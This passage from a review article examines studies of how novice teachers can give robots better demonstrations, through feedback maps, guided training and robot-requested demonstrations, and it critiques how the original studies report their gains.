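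| Condition | Median teaching efficiency | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 7.6% | |
| Map of the robot's paths | 13.4% | 1.76 times as high |
| Map and rules | 14% | 1.84 times as high |

Sena and Howard report an improvement of about 180 percent, but that figure is the new score as a percentage of the old one. The map raised scores by 76 percent. Adding the rules to the map did not significantly improve scores further (p = 0.80), although scores varied less among people who followed the rules.

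The map helped mainly by showing teachers that they had not finished. Without feedback, teachers tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. With the map, everyone came close to full coverage of the start zone. An efficiency of 13.4 percent at nearly full coverage corresponds to about seven demonstrations.

Some of the gain could come from practice, because the paper describes the conditions as successive phases and doesn't mention varying their order. If the order was fixed, everyone who taught with the map had already taught the same maze once without it. The experiment had no group that taught three times without feedback, which would have shown how much people improve through repetition alone.

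It is also impossible to say how much of the shortfall from optimal efficiency the map removed, because that depends on the fewest demonstrations that could teach the whole maze. The map removed 6 percent of the shortfall if that number is one, 23 percent if it is three, and 87 percent if it is seven.

### Showing people plants they had not demonstrated

A map of every possible path is practical in a flat maze but not for a robot that has to reach, grasp, lift and drop. Sena and Howard's second experiment used the plant tray and a larger robot arm with a mechanical hand. The 36 participants worked at a plant-growing site and knew how to sort plants, but had no background in robotics. The robot takes about 25 seconds to pick one plant, so a teacher watching it try all 100 would wait more than 40 minutes after every demonstration.

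Sena and Howard divided the participants into four groups of nine that differed in what they could watch the robot do. Each person taught the task from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

| What people could watch while teaching | Average efficiency | Efficiency in the third session | Plants the robot could not pick, per session | Ambiguous demonstrations, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
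| Nothing until the session was over | 12.8% | 11.4% | 18 | 54 |
| The robot repeating the plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 11.9% | 23 | 51 |
| The robot trying plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 13.7% | 18 | 39 |
| The robot trying the four corner plants and the central one | 23.5% | 27.0% | 31 | 6 |

The figures for plants per session come from dividing Sena and Howard's totals by the 27 sessions in each group. The group that watched the five test plants had by far the highest efficiency. Sena and Howard report a relative improvement of about 169 percent, but this is again a ratio, averaged over the three other groups, so the gain is about 69 percent.

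The test plants helped because they showed how far the robot could generalise. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration did not show this, but it did help people notice slips. Nobody who watched these repeats demonstrated a different plant from the one they had announced, a mistake made three or four times in each of the other groups. People who chose their own test plants did little better than people who saw nothing, so novices apparently don't know which tests are informative.

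However, the group with the highest efficiency left the robot least able to do the job. After their lessons, it could not pick 31 of the 100 plants on average, compared with 18 after lessons without feedback. Judging by the efficiency scores, these teachers gave roughly three demonstrations per session, while the others gave five or six. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers may have stopped too soon or run out of time, since each round of tests took about two minutes.

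The improvement in efficiency therefore comes partly from stopping early, as in the example of the four demonstrations, and partly from wasting fewer demonstrations. Fewer than one in ten of these teachers' demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with about three in ten from people who had no feedback. A fairer test would compare how many plants the robot could pick after the same number of demonstrations from each group.

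This experiment provides better evidence about practice. The three groups without the test plants taught less efficiently in the third session than they had on average in the first two, so teaching the same task repeatedly did not help them. Efficiency in the group with the test plants rose from about 22 percent in the first two sessions to 27 percent in the third. Because this group still had the feedback in the third session, the result doesn't show whether they would have taught well without it.

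### Directing teachers to the weakest area

Sena and Howard's maze rules depend on a distance of 4 centimetres, which makes little sense for another task. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a more general rule in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?* and use it to train people. The learner is the same kind as Sena and Howard's, but the maze is larger, drawn on a whiteboard, and has 56 test points in the start zone.

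After each demonstration, a program generates a path from every test point and gives each area a score *p* that reflects how badly the robot fails there. The score is a weighted sum of the distance between the end of the path and the goal, the amount of the path that runs into obstacles and the amount that leaves the maze. The program then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

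*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

The teacher should start the next demonstration in the area with the highest entropy. The cycle ends when the robot succeeds from at least 90 percent of the starting points. This method doesn't require knowing the best set of demonstrations, but someone has to define success and be able to test the robot from many starting points. A robot could also use entropy to request demonstrations.

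If we apply the formula to one area at a time, it can give lower entropy to areas where the robot does worse. The quantity −*p* log *p* is largest when *p* is about 0.37 and falls back to zero as *p* approaches 1. An area with a score of 0.4 would have almost four times the entropy of an area with a score of 0.9, even though the robot does much worse in the second area. The paper doesn't explain how the program deals with this, so the program may send teachers to places where the robot partly succeeds before places where it fails completely.

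Sakr and colleagues first tested the entropy rule without novices. A program started from each of the 56 points in turn and chose further demonstrations by either the entropy rule or Sena and Howard's rules. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning algorithm or from one of the researchers. By their calculation the entropy rule was 210 percent more efficient, but the comparison was weak. Sena and Howard's 4-centimetre rules came from a start zone of 20 by 6 centimetres, while this one measured 45 by 15, more than five times the area. In 61 percent of trials their rules got stuck because the robot was still failing after the program had demonstrated all the surrounding points.

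Sakr and colleagues then trained 24 novices, who steered the robot with a joystick. Each participant wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene.

1. They gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed, and then saw which test points it had learned.
2. They taught the maze three times with guidance. Half of them saw a heatmap of entropy over the whole start zone, and the other half saw only the single point with the highest entropy.
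3. They taught the same maze again without guidance.
4. They taught a reversed version without guidance, in which the robot started from one point and had to reach any part of a goal zone.

Before training, the median teacher gave six demonstrations in the heatmap group and seven in the single-point group. Afterwards the median was four in both groups and on both tasks. The robot still learned about the same share of the maze, so the training taught people that they needed fewer demonstrations. In interviews, 19 of the 24 teachers said they had begun with a grid of points that covered the corners and places in between. After training, they mostly started in the corners.

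The original error is the opposite of the one Sena and Howard found in their maze, where untrained people gave too few demonstrations. Novices evidently misjudge how much a robot learns from each demonstration, but not always in the same direction.

| | Heatmap group | Single-point group |
|---|---|---|
| Reported improvement, same maze | 140% | 164% |
| Reported improvement, reversed maze | 146% | 198% |
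| Median demonstrations before and after | 6 and 4 | 7 and 4 |

These percentages are probably ratios as well. An increase of 140 percent would multiply efficiency by 2.4, but going from six demonstrations to four with the same coverage multiplies it by only about 1.5, and going from seven to four multiplies it by 1.75. If so, the gains on the same maze are about 40 and 64 percent, and the gain on the reversed maze is 98 percent rather than 198. Elsewhere the paper reports that efficiency fell by 200 percent, but on the usual definition it cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

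The figure for the reversed maze also compares two different tasks. Nobody taught that maze before training, so Sakr and colleagues used people's first attempt at the original maze as the baseline. The goal zone in the reversed maze had only 32 test points, while the original start zone had 56, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect the smaller task. For a fair comparison, people would teach both mazes before and after training.

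The experiment also had no untrained group. Both groups received guidance, and the comparison between them was inconclusive, so the study can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of teaching the maze four times and seeing the result of the first attempt. Sena and Howard's plant growers did not improve through repetition alone, which makes it less likely that practice explains all of the improvement here. But participants in Sakr and colleagues' study saw a full map of successes and failures before their training began, and that may have taught them a lot.

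One participant taught the robot to succeed from the whole start zone with three good demonstrations. If three is the minimum, the typical trained teacher, who gave four, gave only one more than needed. By this rough estimate, training removed two of the three surplus demonstrations in the heatmap group and three of the four in the single-point group. Measured by efficiency, it removed about half of the shortfall from the best possible lesson. The true minimum could be lower than three, and some people would need more because their movements are less smooth. Another participant gave six poor demonstrations, and the robot learned only 43 percent of the zone.

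Teachers who improved did not always feel that they had. Eight of the 24 thought they had done worse after training than before. One of them had gone from 16 demonstrations to four and was "not sure I covered 90%". People who lack confidence in a new strategy may go back to the old one when the guidance stops, but the study did not follow these teachers long enough to find out.

### Movements with a computable optimum

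Howard's group also trained people on simple movements for which the group could calculate the best demonstrations. In Aoyama and Howard's study, people taught a simulated pendulum by marking two states. The robot had to learn two numbers that set how strongly the motor responds to the pendulum's position and to its speed. Each marked state gives one equation, so two states are just enough to find both numbers.

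The choice of states matters because the motor commands contain random error. We can draw each state as an arrow of length 1, with position along one axis and speed along the other. Let ω be the angle between the two arrows and σ² the variance of the random error. If we ignore the small term that pulls the learner's estimates towards zero, the expected squared error in the two numbers is

2σ² / sin² ω.

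The error is smallest when the arrows for the two states are at right angles. It is four times as large at 30 degrees and 33 times as large at 10 degrees, because two nearly identical states give almost the same information about the skill. Aoyama and Howard scored each pair of states as 100 × |sin ω|, where ω is the angle between the arrows, so a pair at right angles scores 100.

The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to a guided group or a control group. In one round, the guided group saw the score for each pair of states and could change the states as often as they liked before submitting them. The maximum score was 100. The guided group's average rose by 39 points from their first attempt, while the control group's fell by 4.

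Without the score on the screen, the guided group scored only 3 points higher than on its first attempt at the same skill, which is not reliably different from the control group. Yet on a second skill, for which it had received no guidance, it scored 35 points higher than before. This is strange because the best pair of states is the same for both skills, so anyone who remembered a good pair could have used it again.

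One possible explanation is that people started lower on the second skill and so had more room to improve. Chance may also have played a part, since the average changes have standard errors of about 10 points. This study is therefore weak evidence for retention. Gains in points are also hard to interpret, because a rise from 20 to 59 cuts the squared error to about a ninth, whereas the same gain from 61 to 100 cuts it to a little over a third.

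In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), Zhu, Sun and Howard had a program choose all the states, partly because earlier work had shown that people choose informative ones badly. Participants supplied the action for each state. In one experiment they drew the force that a simulated two-jointed arm should apply, and in the other they showed a small physical robot how far to move and in which direction. The training therefore covers how well people perform a demonstration, whereas Cakmak and Lopes had the program perform it.

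Each experiment had 32 new participants, randomly divided into a trained group and a control group. Everyone first taught two skills without guidance. For the trained skill the robot had to reach a point, and for the new skill it had to reach a line. Everyone then taught the trained skill eight more times. After each demonstration, the trained group saw an arrow for the action they had given next to an arrow for the correct one. Finally, both groups taught both skills again without guidance.

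Zhu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the numbers the robot learned and the target numbers. The lowest possible error is zero, so a percentage reduction in error is also the share of the gap to the optimum that people closed. The errors in the table are calculated from the percentages and average changes in the paper.

| Average error of the trained group | Simulated arm, trained skill | Simulated arm, new skill | Physical robot, trained skill | Physical robot, new skill |
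|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Eighth guided attempt | 0.9 | | 0.7 | |
| After training, without guidance | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Reduction that remained without guidance | 51% | 50% | 76% | 77% |
| Error if the robot had learned only zeros | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The paper's main figure is a 78.83 percent improvement in teaching the trained skill, averaged over the simulated arm (69.40 percent) and the physical robot (88.26 percent) while people still had the guidance. Without guidance, the average improvement was about 64 percent for both the trained skill and the new skill.

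Practice can't explain these gains. The control group taught the first skill just as often and watched the robot carry out what it had learned, but their error on the simulated arm barely changed. On the physical robot, their error fell somewhat during the unguided practice, though this varied widely between people, and most of the improvement was gone by the final test. Zhu and colleagues noticed that people without guidance adjusted the direction of their actions but kept pushing too hard. Watching the robot miss the target did not show them that force was the problem.

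The bottom row of the table shows how poorly people taught before training. A robot whose numbers were all zero would never apply a force or move, and its error would be the size of the target numbers. Before training, people left the robot with a larger error than this in all four cases. After training, the error was smaller than the all-zero robot's in three of them. In the fourth, the new skill on the physical robot, the error fell by 77 percent but was still about nine times as large as the all-zero robot's.

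The trained teachers may still have been useful, because a robot that never moves will never reach the line either. Part of the problem is the measure, which counts errors in all of the robot's numbers equally. Some of these numbers multiply the robot's position, and others are constants added to every movement. The target point for the physical robot is at 23 and 11 on its two axes. An error of 0.1 in a number that multiplies the position can shift a movement there by more than 2 units, but the same error in a constant shifts it by only 0.1. Even a real share of the distance to zero may therefore be a poor guide to how well the robot moves.

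The new skill was also close to the old one. For the simulated arm, eight of the ten target numbers were the same for both skills. People who had learned how hard to push when the target was a point could use nearly the same forces when it was a line. This transfer is useful but much narrower than learning how to teach an unfamiliar task.

Sun and colleagues tried the same approach on teaching by reward. Their participants graded eight pairs of states and actions, the fewest from which this learner can work out the skill. The ideal grade follows from a formula that penalises both distance from the target and large movements. If the arm is 30 millimetres from the target and moves 20 millimetres, the grade is

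−0.01 × 30² − 0.01 × 20² = −13,

whichever way the arm moves. Few people would guess this, since it seems natural to reward a movement towards the target and punish one away from it. In training, a movement that took the arm straight to the target got the lowest grade of all because it was so large.

Ten people practised with a second bar on the screen that showed the ideal grade. The exercises varied only the direction of the movement at first, then only the distance from the target, then only the size of the movement. Another ten people did the same exercises without the second bar. All twenty taught both skills before and after the exercises.

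| Trained group | Trained skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in grading error | 83% | 64% |
| Reduction in the error of the robot's path | 89% (p = 0.013) | 70% (p = 0.27) |

The control group did not improve significantly on either skill. Because the ideal error is zero, these percentages are also shares of the distance to the ideal. The 70 percent is very uncertain, because with ten people a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that many different behaviours earn the same total reward in the second skill, so the robot's path is an insensitive measure of the grades. The better grades on the new skill are stronger evidence of transfer, although the formula penalises large movements in the same way for both skills.

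Both the baseline and the improvement depend on the researchers' grading scale. Before training, participants didn't know that the scale ignored direction, so large errors were almost inevitable. Much of what they learned was this convention, which would help little with a robot whose rewards follow a different formula.

Sun and colleagues also trained ten more people with the 2024 method, in which the teacher shows the correct action. Robots taught by these people followed the right path more closely than robots taught with grades for the first 2.8 seconds of movement on the trained skill and the first 0.7 seconds on the new one. Over longer periods, the robots taught with grades did better. The ranking of the two kinds of teaching therefore depends on the length of the test, which was one second in the main test.

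### Longer tasks and longer periods

These studies all deal with single movements. Tasks with many steps also require the teacher to divide the work into parts, which novices do badly, as the soil-mixing experiments showed. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues gave people feedback on how they divided the task before they recorded anything. A language model produced its own list of sub-tasks and used it to point out weaknesses in the person's list. Once people had recorded a movement, an augmented-reality headset could show an animated robot performing it on up to four objects at once, so a teacher could see whether a scoop recorded at the sand bucket would also work at the lime.

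Four groups of teachers had the language model, the headset, both or neither, and everyone could replay what they had taught on the real robot. Robots performed better, on both familiar and new tasks, when their teachers had both kinds of feedback than when they had only one kind or just the replay. Teachers with both kinds also predicted the robot's performance more accurately. The weaker results with replay alone agree with Sena and Howard's finding that it does little. The language model's comments on individual demonstrations did not help, so the final system leaves them out. The study measured how much of each task the robot completed, so it shows which feedback worked best but not how close anyone came to an ideal set of demonstrations.

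None of the studies that removed the guidance reports testing people days after training, and "retention" in them seems to mean that people still taught better later in the same session. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned longer test in which people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits. On the first visit, participants will practise dividing up tasks and watch videos of an expert doing it. They will teach with the language model and the headset on the second visit, and teach household tasks of their own choosing on the third.

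The comparison group will skip the first visit but receive the same feedback afterwards, so the study can show whether training beforehand adds anything to feedback, but not how much the feedback itself helps. A practice effect will also be hard to rule out, because the trained group will have taught the robot on an extra day, and Moorman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people improved over repeated sessions. They plan to adjust statistically for the number of visits and demonstrations, but this may not separate the effects of training and practice, since nobody will have the extra visit without the training.

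## Robots that request the demonstrations they need

A robot can choose the start state itself, so the person only has to perform the task from there and needs no training in choosing demonstrations. This avoids the uneven coverage of natural teaching, and the robot can revise its choice after every demonstration. Studies of such robots also show whether people choose better demonstrations on their own after seeing the robot's requests.

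### How a learner picks a situation

A learner that infers a reward from demonstrations can estimate how much it would learn from a demonstration at each possible starting point. It assigns a probability to each candidate reward, predicts the paths a teacher might take from that point under each one, and calculates how much seeing the teacher's path would reduce its uncertainty about the reward on average. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this on a grid where the learner does not know how bad mud, water and lava are. At one stage of learning, the most useful request is for a path from the bottom right square.

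In most earlier methods, the robot asked only for the right action in a single state, whereas in newer ones it asks for whole paths. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner using one such method will probably end up with a nearly optimal policy, even if the expert makes mistakes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the expert performs. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other algorithms to learn an equally transferable reward. These methods were compared with other algorithms, not with demonstrations that people chose themselves.

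The main user studies use a different kind of learner, which practises by trial and error and receives the reward directly. The demonstrations therefore don't have to convey the goal, but they help the robot find successful behaviour sooner. No set of demonstrations is optimal here in the sense used for IRL. The studies instead compare the robot's requests with other ways of choosing demonstrations.

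In *Give Me an Example Like This*, the learner measures its uncertainty by its prediction errors. At each step of an attempt, it compares the value it had predicted with the reward it receives plus the value it now predicts for the remaining steps. The average size of this difference over the attempt is its uncertainty about the attempt's starting point. When a new attempt ranks among the more uncertain of the recent ones, the learner requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting point in its recent history.

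### Requested starts against people's own

The 18 people in that study each used a joystick to give 60 demonstrations of a navigation task under each of three methods. In one, they chose the starting points themselves. In another, they answered the robot's requests for whole paths. In the third, they took over for a few steps whenever the robot was uncertain.

With whole-path requests, the robot reached its final success rate after about 54,000 steps of practice, compared with 93,000 when people chose which demonstrations to give and 69,000 when they took over from the robot. People spent less than half as much time answering requests as choosing demonstrations themselves, and rated the mental demand about half as high (4.6 against 9.1). Taking over required the most time from people, and most of those demonstrations showed the robot how to recover from problems instead of how to avoid them.

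The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the choice of starts may explain only part of the gap. The algorithm that learned from people's chosen starts needed 93,000 steps. In a simulation of the same task, it needed about 97,000 when a program picked the starts at random and supplied the paths. The result with people was hardly better, although all 18 had some experience of machine learning.

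Requests can also help a robot that only copies actions. In *EgoGuide* (2026), people recorded demonstrations without a robot present while a program guided where they began each one. After 200 recordings of a pepper-sorting task, the robot succeeded 50 percent of the time when the recordings had guided starts and 10 percent when they did not. The guidance added about four seconds per recording.

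### Whether people choose better afterwards

Hou and Eiben tested whether the order of a robot's requests affects how people teach later. After one full demonstration, their robot practises close to the goal and works backwards along the demonstrated path as it succeeds. It also requests increasingly difficult demonstrations, each from a new starting point further from the goal than the last.

They compared this with the uncertainty method from the 2024 study. The 26 participants, 13 per group, used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube past an obstacle to a goal. The experiment had four phases, each with ten successful demonstrations.

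1. People chose the starts they thought would help the robot most.
2. The robot requested the starts, and the screen marked each one so that people could look for a pattern.
3. People chose the starts again without guidance.
4. People chose the starts for a new task with a second obstacle.

| Median (range of the middle half) | Rising difficulty | Driven by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts in phase 2 | 5 (3 to 7) | 11 (6 to 21) |
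| Gain in the robot's success rate from phase 1 to phase 3 | 0.15 (0 to 0.45) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Robot's success rate in phase 3 | 0.90 (0.45 to 1) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Robot's success rate in phase 4 | 0.45 (0 to 0.95) | 0 (0 to 0) |

All four differences are statistically significant. The median time for phase 2 was also about 60 percent lower with requests of rising difficulty, and judging by the test statistic, everyone in that group finished before anyone in the other. Part of this saving comes from the method itself, because a path that starts near the goal is short and easy. The times also include the robot's practice between requests. Participants' workload ratings did not differ reliably, which Hou and Eiben attribute to the awkward joystick.

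Each group's demonstrations trained a different algorithm, so the success rates in phases 3 and 4 don't show how well the two groups taught. In simulations of the phase 3 task, where both algorithms learned from demonstrations by the same expert, the robot succeeded every time with the rising-difficulty method but only about 40 percent of the time with the other. The gap of 0.9 against 0 and the gap on the new task therefore reflect both the quality of the teaching and the ability of the learner.

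The gain from phase 1 to phase 3 is a cleaner measure because it compares each person's demonstrations on the same algorithm. But the study had no practice-only group, and everyone had given at least 20 successful demonstrations by phase 3, so some of the improvement may come from better joystick control or from thinking about the task for longer.

The group with uncertainty-driven requests can't serve as a control for the effect of practice, although it practised just as much as the other group and its median gain was zero. At least ten of its 13 members trained a robot that never succeeded in phase 3, and a success rate of zero can't reveal small improvements in teaching. In the other group, the quartiles imply that at least four people had already trained their robots to succeed at least 45 percent of the time before they saw any request.

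Researchers could train both algorithms on the demonstrations already recorded from both groups in phases 1 and 3, then check whether the people who saw rising difficulty improved more as teachers with either algorithm. Measuring how much practice contributes would require a new group that teaches without ever receiving requests.

Participants' descriptions suggest that they learned something from the robot's requests. When the requests grew harder, eight of 13 participants described an easy-to-hard pattern, and seven said they had adopted it in phase 3. When the requests were based on the robot's uncertainty, only one of 13 recognised that it was asking about areas where it lacked confidence. Five changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot needed help in those areas.

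Learning to start near the goal suits teachers of a robot that practises from easy to hard, but it could harm another learner. In Cakmak and Lopes's navigation tasks, starting very close to the goal was a common mistake that usually gave the IRL learner almost no information. Hou and Eiben's requests may have been easy to understand because they match how people already like to teach. Teachers would have to set that habit aside to follow requests based on the robot's uncertainty.

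A robot could also show people its uncertainty directly. In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), 12 people taught a robot with or without a display of where outcomes differed from its predictions. They tended to demonstrate where the robot failed when they had no display, and where the difference was large when they had one. In a follow-up simulation, diverse, widely spread demonstrations had a significant effect on learning, so a display that draws people to a few surprising spots may not be an improvement. *Making Learner Weakness Actionable for Learning from Demonstration with Novice Teachers* proposes a map of the areas where the robot still performs poorly, which lets the teacher choose what to demonstrate.

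### Giving a reason with the request

A robot that specifies only the start state of a demonstration does not tell the person what to emphasise on the way to the goal. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop, always keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the distance, or may have been too busy with the cup to control it, and the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

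The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses this variation to decide what to ask about. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with the variation from simulated demonstrators who either pursue that feature or ignore it. It then names the features the teacher seems to have ignored and asks for new demonstrations that address them.

Twelve people tested the requests by guiding a real robot arm that carried a mug. The experimenters told them all four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Each person taught under three conditions in varying order.

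| Condition | What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Asked the person to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table | −0.018 |
| Request after an attempt | Carried out the movement as it had learned it, then asked for a better one | −0.016 |
| Request with a reason | Named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it | +0.021 |

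In each condition, people gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop. The robot combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a new reward. The last column shows the resulting change in the true reward of the movements it selected, where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best. Requests with a reason did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but the improvement was only about 2 percent of that range.

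Most of this advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it relied mainly on the new demonstrations to set that feature's weight and on the earlier ones to set the others. It did not do this in the other two conditions because it had no grounds for assuming what people had attended to. Without this method, demonstrations requested with a reason changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as those in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the method in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, though they still favored requests with a reason.

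A stated reason therefore helped the robot interpret the demonstrations more than it improved them. Milli and Dragan showed how a robot can go wrong by assuming that someone is teaching when they are just doing the task. That assumption is better justified when the robot has named the feature it needs help with, because the person is then answering a specific question.

The reason the robot gave changed how people taught. They nearly always said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot's attempt they often picked the wrong one. Their movements also varied more on the features it had not named. But the average distance they kept from the laptop or the person hardly changed. The phrase "uncertain how to handle" the laptop can reasonably be read in two ways, and some people demonstrated a safe working distance while others stayed as far away as they could. These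 demonstrations move the learned weight in opposite directions.

Workload ratings and demonstration times were about the same in all three conditions. Five people preferred the stated reason, five preferred to watch an attempt first, and two preferred the request alone. One person who preferred to watch first said correcting a movement was easier than working from a description.

The conditions also favoured the stated reason because the robot always named the right feature. In normal use it would sometimes name the wrong one, and the weighting would then make it rely on the wrong demonstrations. The robot also did not ask for demonstrations from a particular starting point, as Hou and Eiben's did. A study that combined such requests with stated reasons could test whether people learn more from uncertainty-driven requests when the robot explains why it needs help there.

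### What an uninformed learner cannot ask for

A learner has to choose its requests without knowing the answers. The two-road example shows the effect when the true cost ratio is 10 and the learner knows only that both costs lie between 0 and 1.

An informed teacher, who knows the ratio, starts at *r* = 9, where the detour is nine times as long as the dark road. The learner would have no reason to request this start first, because only 5.6 percent of the candidates predict the detour. The likely answer is the dark road, which would rule out very little. The learner expects to gain 0.3 bits of information from *r* = 9 and 1 bit from *r* = 1, where the two routes are equally likely.

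If the map offers every ratio and the learner always requests the start that splits the remaining candidates in half, teaching goes as follows.

| Request | Start requested | Teacher's route | Cost ratio must be | Volume left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r* = 1 | Detour | at least 1 | 50% |
| 2 | *r* = 2 | Detour | at least 2 | 25% |
| 3 | *r* = 4 | Detour | at least 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | *r* = 8 | Detour | at least 8 | 6.3% |
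| 5 | *r* = 16 | Dark road | 8 to 16 | 3.1% |
| 6 | *r* = 10.7 | Dark road | 8 to 10.7 | 1.6% |
| 7 | *r* = 9.1 | Detour | 9.1 to 10.7 | 0.8% |

The informed teacher reaches 1.0 percent with two demonstrations, at *r* = 9 and *r* = 11. The learner needs seven when it chooses them itself, and after four requests it has learned slightly less than it would from the teacher's first demonstration.

Learners in classification tasks face the same limit. In the optimal sequence that Cakmak and Thomaz taught people to follow, one example changes every irrelevant feature at once. A learner has to test one feature at a time, because if it changed several and the new example turned out not to belong to the category, it wouldn't know which changes mattered.

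Human teachers aren't optimal, however, so a robot's requests can be useful without matching the optimum. In Task 2 of the navigation study, one well-chosen request with two possible answers would have conveyed about as much as the average unguided demonstration. Unguided demonstrations conveyed more than that in the other three tasks, though a requested path with several junctions could also convey more.

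In some settings, requests may also work nearly as well as informed teaching. Brown and Niekum compared three request strategies with SCOT, which needs the optimal policy and so can't be run by a learner. They used 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. One strategy asked about the state where the learner was least sure which action to take, and after many requests it did no better than random. The best strategy asked about the state where the learner's current policy risked losing the most reward, and it came close to SCOT. They measured lost reward, so a learner could score well without accurately estimating weights that had little effect on its behaviour.

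Teachers and learners can also choose the examples together. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021) studies concept learning and proves that an optimal teacher who adds examples to the learner's own questions needs at most twice as many examples as an optimal teacher working alone. A learner that only asks questions can need arbitrarily many times more examples than the optimal teacher.

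In the two-road example, if a person opened with *r* = 9 and left the rest to the learner, it would request *r* = 18, *r* = 12 and *r* = 10.3. Only 0.7 percent of the candidates would then remain, after four demonstrations instead of seven. This reduction depends on the person's first choice, because someone who opened with *r* = 1 would give the learner the demonstration it would have requested first.
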